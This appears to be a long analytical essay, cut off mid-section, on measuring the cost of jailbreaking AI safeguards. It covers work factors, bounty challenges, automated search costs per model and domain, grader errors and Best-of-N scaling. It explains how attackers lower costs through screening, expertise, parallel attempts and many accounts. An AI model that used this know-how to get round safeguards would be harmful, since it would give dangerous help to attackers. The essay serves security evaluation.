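# The falling cost of automated attacks on AI safeguards, and what it does to work-factor reasoning

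## What a work factor is, and why AI safeguards fit the idea badly

In computer security, a work factor is the effort needed to defeat a protection, measured in money, time, attempts or another stated unit. The idea is useful because hardly any protection is perfect, and a lock is good enough for most purposes if picking it takes more time or money than a thief has. AI companies now have a similar problem with the safeguards meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from their models, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. The companies cannot prove that nobody will ever get round these safeguards, but they can try to show that doing so takes too much effort.

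The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the work-factor principle in a 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that a designer should compare "the cost of circumventing the mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker". Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. If an attacker has to type each guess at a terminal and a guess takes five seconds, trying them all takes about 26 days of nonstop typing, which is enough protection for many purposes. Saltzer and Schroeder also imagined an attacker with a large computer that could try a million passwords a second. That attacker is five million times faster and gets through the same list in under half a second.

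In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder treated the fast attacker as a special case, associated with industrial espionage and military security. That had changed by about 1990, when Klein, writing on password cracking, reported that attackers had thousands of times the computing power of ten years earlier, partly because they had learned to split the work among networked machines that stood idle at night. A single workstation could test a dictionary of 250,000 words in under five minutes. A designer who expects faster attackers can still ask for longer passwords. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible passwords by 26, so the designer knows in advance exactly how much protection it adds.

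Saltzer and Schroeder noted that most protections offer no such calculation. They listed the work factor separately from their eight main design principles, as an idea from physical security that applies "only imperfectly" to computers. Many computer mechanisms, they pointed out, cannot be defeated by systematically trying possibilities, so an attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or search for an error in the implementation. It is very hard to estimate reliably how long either will take.

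Analysts' views have since softened somewhat. Smith (2012) reviewed how the 1975 principles had fared and found that most analysts had come to accept the work factor, because the profession had gained enough experience with other kinds of weakness to apply it beyond passwords and encryption keys. But Smith added that work factors for different weaknesses often cannot be compared. Guessing a key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, though they take quite different kinds of effort. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) adds a further condition by defining a system's work factor as the effort or time an intruder can expect to need "when using specified amounts of expertise and resources". An estimate of ten hours therefore means little without a description of the intruder's expertise and resources.

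### The safeguards on a language model

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train its many numerical parameters on an enormous body of writing, then on examples of good and bad answers. Because the writing includes a great deal of chemistry, biology and computer code, a capable model can help with dangerous projects as well as with homework, unless the developer tries to prevent it.

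The most basic safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Many companies add classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. In account enforcement, the company looks for customers who seem to be misusing the service and restricts or bans them. Large developers combine all of these. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company protects its Astra model against cyber misuse with trained refusals, classifiers and a later search through past activity for signs of abuse. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

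Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that a system deny access by default and grant it only under stated conditions. Refusals and classifiers work the other way round, because a chatbot answers unless the model or a classifier recognises the request as harmful. A general-purpose assistant probably has to work this way, since nobody can list all the permissible questions. But Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a mistake in a mechanism that works by exclusion tends to let people in, and may go unnoticed in normal use.

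A jailbreak is an input that exploits such a mistake to get a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others, which limits their value to someone with a long project and many questions. A universal jailbreak is more serious, because the attacker can reuse it on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or hacking. Studies set the threshold for universality differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

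The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had examined. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models they tested, but they had deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, so their result does not contradict the institute's.

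### Jailbreaking as a search for errors

Someone looking for a jailbreak works by trial and error, like someone guessing a password. But the password guesser has a complete list of candidates and knows that one of them is right, and so knows the maximum number of attempts before starting. The jailbreaker has no complete list, because people can express the same request in endlessly many ways, and does not know how many of those ways would work. This is the search for an implementation error that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, where the implementation is the boundary between requests the model answers and requests it refuses. That boundary came from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote down, and nobody can check it line by line for gaps.

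Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that such errors exist. They reported that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had succeeded every time, and that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Given the institute's record, the developer of a language model should probably assume the same. The uncertainty is about how long an attacker will take to find an error, but testers can repeat this kind of search and count the results, which makes a work factor for jailbreaks conceivable.

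The experiment by Timm and colleagues illustrates how far counting goes. The team collected 67 components of known attacks, which combine into more than 100 million distinct variants. That was far too many to try, so they tested 1,000 chosen at random. Of these, 63 were universal jailbreaks against xAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 were universal jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the team's toolkit, finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

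These are work factors for an attacker who searches in that way, and a different attacker gets a different figure. When experts chose the combinations instead of drawing them at random, 385 of their 500 variants were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Against Grok, about three in four expert variants succeeded, compared with about one in sixteen random ones. The safeguards and the stock of components were the same but the expertise differed, which is why Shirey requires anyone who states a work factor to specify the attacker's expertise.

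Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues could therefore give only a lower bound on what an attacker using their method would probably have to spend on these models. The true cost might be far higher, or the search might never succeed. But a failed search is weaker evidence than it looks. If no variant in a random sample of 1,000 works, the share that works could still be as high as about three in a thousand, by the usual 95% standard. Among 100 million variants, that would be 300,000 jailbreaks. The sample also provides no evidence about attacks built from components outside the collection.

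Developers' own figures are often even further from a work factor. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it covers only attacks OpenAI already had. It doesn't measure how long an attacker would take to find one that still succeeds or to invent a new one. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. The retests show that old gaps have stayed closed, but they cannot show that no others exist. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this difficulty too. They called preventing all unauthorised use a "negative" requirement, and noted that proving a system meets it would require anticipating every possible threat.

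In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of academic tests. They argue that classical security assesses whether an attack is feasible on a realistic budget, while tests of language models mostly record whether it succeeds within a fixed number of tries. A model that fails on the first try and one that fails on the tenth can both be recorded as having a 100% attack success rate, although the second took ten times the effort to break.

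Some testers do measure effort. The UK AI Security Institute timed its experts as they looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, roughly a fortyfold difference. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies described a similar spread between companies, with about 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and five hours for others'. So safeguards can become much harder to defeat, and the time experts need can measure the improvement. But the 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak. If someone publishes a seven-hour jailbreak and the company doesn't fix the weakness, the next attacker may need only minutes, whereas guessing one password doesn't make a different one easier to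 guess.

### Margins, and the units of cost

Whether a cost deters anyone depends on what that person can spend. The ratio of the two is the margin:

margin = cost of the attack / attacker's resources

The margin is the cost of an attack divided by the attacker's budget, so both have to be in the same unit. Suppose a jailbreak costs $5,000 to develop and an attacker has $1,000. The margin is 5, and the attacker cannot afford the attack. If a better search tool cuts the cost to $500, the margin falls to 0.5 and the same attacker can afford the attack twice, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. A criminal group with $50,000 could have paid the original price ten times. A model's margin therefore depends on who is attacking it and when.

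An attacker can also get lucky in a search. An attacker who has time to try a tenth of the four-letter passwords faces a margin of 10 but still has a one in ten chance of success. A margin above 1 means that the attacker lacks the resources for a full search, or for one of average length, depending on which the ratio uses.

The effort needed to attack a safeguard can be measured in dollars or in several other units, and automation affects each measure differently.

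- Expert hours are the time that skilled people spend on the attack. Automation cuts these the most, since software can take over the work of composing attempts and judging the replies.
- Attempts are the tries an attacker makes before one succeeds. Automation makes each try cheaper, but a crude automated search may need many more of them than an expert would.
- Dollars cover wages, computing and access to the model. They fall when a machine does work that people used to do for pay, though some of the saving goes on the extra attempts.
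- Elapsed time is the time on the clock from start to success. It shrinks if the attacker can run attempts side by side, and shrinks much less if each attempt has to wait for the result of the one before.
- Accounts are the customer identities that an attacker uses up as the company bans them. Automation does little to reduce this cost, and may increase it if a flood of failed attempts attracts attention.

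The figures from Timm and colleagues illustrate how an attacker can trade expert hours for more attempts. Drawing combinations at random needed no expert to pick them, but it used about 12 times as many variants per success as the experts did against Grok, and about 26 times as many against Gemini. The extra attempts might matter to an attacker who risks a ban with every failure, but hardly to one who only pays a few cents for each. Since an attack usually uses several of these resources together, a safeguard may still stop an attacker who has enough money but too few accounts.

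For most of the history of computer security, skilled labour was the scarce resource. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that in ordinary hacking, sophisticated attacks took deep expertise and manual work, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or turned automated tools on thousands. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, can now probe thousands of targets, adapting as they go, at almost no additional cost. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked its model Mythos Preview to look for serious software flaws overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning.

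Both examples concern flaws in ordinary software rather than AI safeguards, but both kinds of work involve a patient search for someone else's mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it was very hard to estimate how long such a search would take, even when people had to do it. It is unclear whether any margin can last if an attacker can instead rent automated tools by the hour and run a thousand copies at once.

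## How the cost of a jailbreak is measured

To find out whether a margin is shrinking, testers have to measure the cost of a jailbreak repeatedly over time. They have mainly used three measures: the time an expert needs, the prize needed to get someone to find a jailbreak, and the computing bill for an automated search. The results range from $24 to 3,700 hours of work. Some of that spread comes from real differences between safeguards, but much of it comes from differences in what the testers counted.

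### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measured the expert time needed for a jailbreak, which rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The attack that took more than seven hours performed about as well as the one that took 10 minutes.

Both of those times concern biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else. Models have stayed easy to jailbreak for other requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described a model that the institute's team jailbroke in about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company may build a classifier for only one category of request, which leaves the others much more exposed. So a work factor applies to a particular model and kind of request, and a single figure for the whole model could be wrong by a factor of 30.

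More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. The institute analysed a public attack competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, and found that general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). It attributes the improvement to the money and effort some companies have spent on safeguards.

Luck also affects these times, and each published figure seems to come from a single search. If, as a simplification, an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of the search and needs seven hours on average, the expert has a one in ten chance of finishing within 45 minutes and a one in ten chance of needing more than 16 hours. On the same assumption, the times for two equally strong models would differ at least twofold in about two-thirds of comparisons. The newer model's time would be at least 40 times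 the older model's by chance in only about one comparison in 40. The institute's headline result therefore probably reflects a real improvement, but a gap of two or three hours between two companies' models could easily be due to chance.

Davies called time to attack a "pretty rough metric", and one problem with it is that the experts keep improving. Davies said that each time defenders made progress over two years of testing, the team came up with more sophisticated attacks. The team may now achieve much more in seven hours than it did when it started, so the raw times probably understate how much the best safeguards have improved. They also understate how long a novice would need, which the institute expects to be far more than seven hours. Expert time also stops being informative once software carries out most of the attack, since an attack that needs no expert still costs something.

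### Bounties

Money is a more general unit, because it can pay for experts, tools and computing. In the early 2000s Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of a new way to break it. Roughly, the owner offers a reward and raises it until someone reports a flaw. Finding a flaw probably costs more than any reward that goes unclaimed. The reward someone finally claims is a rough ceiling on the cost, since few people would knowingly work at a loss. The owner doesn't have to guess which methods attackers will use, because the participants choose their own.

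Anthropic has run two exercises of this kind, which are easy to confuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier one. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype system in which classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. Over two months they tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

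Accounts of this exercise usually mention 3,000 hours of work. The team estimated the hours by counting the blocks of time in which each participant used the system, then calibrating the result against hours that participants reported in a survey. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" reflects the low end of the range. The prototype was also far too strict for customers. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, and refusing that much makes a system harder to break because it blocks attacks along with legitimate requests.

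By February 2025, Anthropic had a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company opened a public challenge that month, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The system held for five days. Then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company eventually paid the four $55,000 in total.

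In Schechter's terms, $20,000 was enough to buy a universal jailbreak of that system. Nobody knows whether $2,000 would have been enough, because Anthropic didn't raise the prize gradually. For the prototype, $15,000 was not enough to buy one, at least from invited participants within two months.

The 3,700 hours are harder to interpret because they are the combined time of 339 people, about 11 hours each on average, and many of them presumably made the same failed attempts. The winning team's hours would be closer to a work factor, but Anthropic didn't publish them. The 500-fold difference between this total and the institute's seven hours doesn't measure how much harder Anthropic's system was to break, because the seven hours were a single expert's time on a different system.

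The prize money is also an unreliable measure of labour costs. Spread over 3,700 hours, $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour, much less than a security specialist would charge. Many participants must have taken part for fun, reputation or a chance at the prize money, and an attacker who had to hire them would pay more.

The public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix the weaknesses they found.

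When a grader scores the attacks, participants can attack the scoring as well as the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the best-scoring reports in the earlier exercise had done this, some with very long answers that earned points for their length. A bounty therefore measures the cost of satisfying the grader, which may be less than the cost of getting useful help with a weapon.

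The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single jailbreak that answered every question, since one that worked on only some of them would still show a worrying gap. The results give his objection some support. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest, and the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten.

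Anthropic would reply that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker with only partial help would soon get stuck. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This argument works well for a novice who needs help with every step, provided the steps are independent. It is much weaker for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, for whom the relevant work factor is the cost of a partial jailbreak.

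Bounties also cover too few companies to allow comparisons across the industry. Adam Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that give outsiders a concrete way to report a jailbreak, and that both run bounties for weapons-related ones. Jailbreaks of Google's and xAI's models have no comparable price.

### The dollar cost of an automated search

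Gleave leads FAR.AI, whose leaderboard runs the same automated test on every company's model. Timm and colleagues began with 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, of which 1,000 were random combinations and 500 were put together by a single experienced red-teamer. They had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Testing every candidate with every request on four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team screened the candidates in three stages and judged each domain separately.

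The team first tested every candidate on eight requests in a domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. It then tested the survivors on 24 different requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, it tested the rest on all 72 requests and called a candidate universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. Most candidates failed at the first stage, which kept the cost down.

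To turn the results into a cost, Timm and colleagues imagined an attacker who works through the candidates in random order, gives each a quick screening, tests the survivors thoroughly and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The expected cost is a product of four terms:

cost = price per attempt × samples per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt comes from the amount of text the model reads and writes and the rate its developer charges for it.

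The samples per candidate are the attempts the attacker makes to test each candidate. Screening takes 8 attempts. A candidate that passes needs another 95, because the thorough test takes 103 and includes the first 8. If a share *s* of candidates passes the screening, the average is 8 + 95*s*. The thorough test needs 103 attempts to tell a jailbreak with an 85% success rate from one with 75%, with an 80% chance of accepting the former and a 5% chance of accepting the latter. To tell 80% from 75% as reliably, the attacker would need 441 attempts.

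The number of candidates an attacker has to try depends on how common universal jailbreaks are. If one candidate in 100 passes both tests, that number is 100 on average.

The correction allows for jailbreaks that are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of candidates by comparing the components they share with all the components in either, leaving out any that every candidate contains. For *n* equally good jailbreaks where each pair overlaps by a fraction *r*, the correction is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. It is 1 if the jailbreaks have nothing in common and *n* if they are all the same. For ten such jailbreaks with an overlap of one-ninth, it is 2.

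Some invented numbers show how the terms combine. Suppose an attempt costs $0.01, one candidate in ten passes the screening, one in 100 is universal and the correction is 2. The average candidate takes 8 + 9.5 = 17.5 samples, so the expected cost is

$0.01 × 17.5 × 100 × 2 = $35

An attacker who skips the screening and gives every candidate the thorough test pays

$0.01 × 103 × 100 × 2 = $206

Screening is nearly six times cheaper and loses very little accuracy. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests, while one that works on 20% has about a 6% chance. The attacker gets this saving by improving the testing procedure, without improving the jailbreaks.

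The correction for near-duplicates is the least convincing part of the formula. If an attacker draws candidates at random, the expected number of draws before the first success depends on how many candidates work, not how alike they are. For that attacker, the cost in the example would be $17.50. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how exposed the model is, which is partly how Timm and colleagues defend it. One repair may stop ten variations on the same idea, whereas unrelated jailbreaks may each need their own.

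### Results by model and domain

The estimates by Timm and colleagues for July 2026 are below. "More than $14,200" means that the random search found no universal jailbreak.

| Model and method | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | more than $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without screening | $719 | more than $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
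| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | more than $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without screening | $3,300 | more than $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5, either method | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, either method | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |

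Biology is the exception for the two weaker models, as it was in the institute's timings. When the team sent biological requests without a jailbreak, Grok's provider blocked more than 80% of them before the model began to answer, and Google blocked nearly all of them. Google blocked almost none of the requests in the other four domains, as one would expect if it had built a separate filter mainly for biology.

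FAR.AI's headline figure of $58 for Grok is lower than anything in the table because it is an average. The team divided its total spending on random search against Grok, which must have been about $3,650, by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker who needs one jailbreak for one domain has to keep paying until the first success in that domain, and the sequential estimate also includes the thorough test and the correction for near-duplicates.

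The average also counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in any one of the five domains, and most of the jailbreaks the random search found worked in only one. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing $58 as the price of an attack that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". The random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

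The two methods even give different answers about which of Grok's domains is weakest. Cyber is the weakest by the average, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the sequential estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search succeeded, at $206. The likely reason is that the search found many cyber jailbreaks that resemble one another, which lowers the average but increases the correction for similarity.

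Other choices also change the dollar figures. Using three screening samples instead of eight lowers Grok's median cost across the domains from $164 to $122, and using 30 raises it to $323. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so the leaderboard supports the claim that Grok is easier to jailbreak than Gemini much better than it supports any particular price.

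### What expertise is worth

For Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. A more focused effort would probably have done better still, because the expert hadn't tailored the candidates to either model and had to spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies.

However, a random search could locate the weak points about as well as the expert could, though it wasted more attempts. Across the ten combinations of the two models and five domains, the success rates of the random and expert candidates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

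In the invented example, suppose three in four of an expert's candidates are universal and nine in ten pass the screening. Each candidate now takes 93.5 samples, because nearly all of them go on to the thorough test, but the attacker needs only 1.33 candidates on average. With the price and the correction unchanged, the cost falls from $35 to about $2.50. The saving of about $32.50 wouldn't pay for much of an expert's time, but that time can be a fixed cost that the attacker pays once, because anyone who obtains the list of good combinations can reuse it on the next model.

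FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out fixed costs. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has their toolkit, and the formula doesn't include the work of building it, the expert's wages or the accounts that the developer bans. The launch post acknowledges that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price, so they aren't the quantity Schechter had in mind. A seller of jailbreaks would want to recover the cost of the toolkit and would charge more to a buyer with no alternative.

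The formula also covers only the cost of finding a jailbreak, and one that is cheap to find may be awkward to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system that would take this into account. It would grade jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

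### The meaning of "more than $14,200"

The formula divides by the number of successes, so it can't be used when a search finds none. Timm and colleagues replaced the zero with 3, because up to about three in 1,000 candidates could succeed even if a random sample of 1,000 finds none. They used the cost at that success rate as the lower bound.

The size of the test therefore determines the size of the bound. If the team had tried 10,000 candidates and found nothing, the same method would have given a bound of about $142,000, and with 100 candidates, about $1,420. The safeguards would have been the same in both cases as in the actual test. A tester with a small budget can only report a small bound, however strong the model is.

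The same $14,200 also appears wherever the search failed, for Grok's biology safeguards and for all the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell from it which of these is the strongest. Breaking any of them this way might cost $15,000 or $15 million.

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. This bound applies to the average cost of a search, so a particular attacker may succeed after spending less. If the average is exactly $14,200, an attacker has about a one in ten chance of succeeding within the first $1,500. For a company worried about a single catastrophic misuse by any of a thousand attackers, that chance may matter more than the average.

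The bound also depends on the kind of search. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that learns from each of the target's responses, because running them on so many candidates and requests would have been too expensive. That was reasonable for a minimum standard, but they say adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no finite price in any domain.

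There was already reason to think Fable 5 could be broken. In June 2026, about a month before FAR.AI tested the model, the security specialist Bruce Schneier drew attention to a jailbreak of it in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the leaderboard, since a jailbreak can work on some requests and still fall well short of 75%, and Anthropic may have fixed the weakness before the test.

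### Errors in the grading

All of these costs depend on which attempts are counted as successes. FAR.AI used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score each answer on whether it complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. To check the grader, team members labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader's results matched theirs on 89% of the answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

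The team reached these figures after rechecking the 84 answers on which the grader and the human labels had disagreed. Before that, the error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. Rechecking only the disagreements slightly favors the grader, because it can reveal that the grader was right but can't reveal mistakes that the grader and the human both made.

A grader that misses nearly a quarter of successes could make a model look safer than it is. If the misses were spread evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of them would score about 69% and fail the 75% test. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The misses probably aren't that even, since hundreds of the expert's candidates passed the test against Grok. But the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is less certain than it appears from the table.

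It is less clear how grading errors affect the results for the two strongest models. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the human check used the older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it found no real jailbreak among 200 answers. That is a good sign for those models' safeguards, but without any real jailbreaks, the check couldn't measure how often the grader misses one. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't change the comparison between models. They are very likely right about the gap between Grok and Fable 5, since the errors would have to be enormous to close it.

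The graders also didn't check whether the dangerous information was correct. This used to be a larger concern, because some jailbreaks seemed to make models less capable. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave discussed ETH Zurich research in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and more recent Anthropic work in which the newest models lost almost none. Gleave concluded that developers shouldn't rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

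Gleave also warned against the common academic shortcut of counting an attempt as successful if the answer begins with a phrase of agreement. OpenAI now trains its models to respond to dangerous requests politely, with harmless information. Someone who asks how to build explosives may receive a list of licensed pyrotechnicians, which would be counted as a jailbreak under this shortcut. Careless grading can therefore make a work factor look too low as easily as too high.

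### Newer models

FAR.AI's July figures are for models that have since had successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers releases up to November 2026, tests 54 models for resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. It gives the chance that an attack breaks the safeguards in one attempt. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

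These percentages can't be used directly in FAR.AI's formula because they are averages over many attacks and requests. A rate of 5.7% could mean that every attack occasionally works or that a few attacks nearly always do. If a few nearly always work, an attacker who finds one has a universal jailbreak and can reuse it cheaply. If every attack works only occasionally, the attacker has to keep paying for failures, and the cost depends on the price of an attempt and on whether the chance of success falls with repeated attempts.

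## What many attempts in parallel change

The simplest repeated attack has the same chance of success, p, every time. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, so that p = 0.001. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes about 3,000 has a 95% chance. At $0.01 each, 3,000 attempts cost $30.

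If each attempt takes 30 seconds, making 3,000 in sequence takes 25 hours. An attacker who runs 1,000 at once needs three rounds, or about 90 seconds, and the full search still costs $30. Running attempts in parallel can cost a little more on average, because an attacker who makes them in sequence can stop at the first success. The average is about $9.50 in sequence, compared with about $15 for an attacker who pays for 1,000 attempts at a time.

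Parallel copies therefore defeat protections that rely on using up an attacker's time. Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password took 26 days to guess at one terminal, but 1,000 terminals would get through the same list in 38 minutes. Forced delays after a wrong guess, limits on requests per minute and monthly password changes rely on time in the same way. For an AI company, the most important loss is probably the chance to respond. Staff may notice a stream of refused requests within 25 hours and close the account or fix the weakness, but nobody can do that in 90 seconds. Limits on each account still help unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, which adds to the attacker's costs.

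### Uneven difficulty

The formula treats every request as equally hard, but a model may refuse one request almost always and another only half the time. Statisticians often describe this kind of variation with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). For a given average, a smaller a means that more requests have a p very close to zero.

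If p varies across requests in this way, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N. For large N, that is roughly

C × N^(−a)

where C depends on a and b but not on N. Making ten times as many attempts therefore divides the unbroken share by 10^a, which is 10 if a = 1 and about 3 if a = 0.5.

The table gives the share of requests still unbroken for four invented models. On all four, 1% of first attempts succeed.

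| Attempts per request | p = 1% for every request | Beta, a = 1, b = 99 | Beta, a = 0.5, b = 49.5 | p = 100% for one request in 100, 0% for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 57% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 22% | 99% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 1% | 7% | 99% |

A tester who tried each request once couldn't tell these models apart, but an attacker who tried each request 1,000 times would succeed on nearly every request against one model and only 1% against another.

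Hard requests dominate the later part of the curve because the easy ones have already been broken. In the a = 1 example, the requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts have an average p of 0.09%, compared with 1% for all requests at the start. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this explanation with data from mathematics problems and jailbreaks. The chance of failing on any single one fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts, while the average over all of them usually followed a power law. They also proved that the average can follow a power law only if the distribution of p does so near zero. The average for Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, which is consistent with the theory, because attackers had broken every request within the permitted number of attempts and no very hard requests remained to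 slow the curve.

Real defences can be as hard to tell apart as the invented models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two on a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). One defence asked the model to judge each request before answering it, and stopped 99.8% of single attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, the attacker had succeeded on 12 requests against self-judgement and 10 against the classifier. If all the requests had been equally hard, the formula would have predicted about 18 and 99. The classifier let through about 20 times as many attempts, but they were concentrated on a few requests.

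### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In the best-known experiment with repeated attempts, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with random superficial changes, until the model gave a harmful answer. They got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered attempt had succeeded on 0.6% of the requests with Claude and none with Gemini. A run on GPT-4o with up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and got harmful answers to half of the requests.

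Those models are now two years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The shape of the curve has had more influence. Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with the power law

−log(success rate) = c × N^(−k)

where c and k differ between models. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so this is nearly the same law as the one from the Beta distribution, with k in place of a. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

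Unlike someone with a universal jailbreak, a Best-of-N attacker has to run a new search for each question, so a project with ten difficult questions needs ten searches. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful text prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, which suggests that luck played a large part in the first success.

### Corrections to the curve

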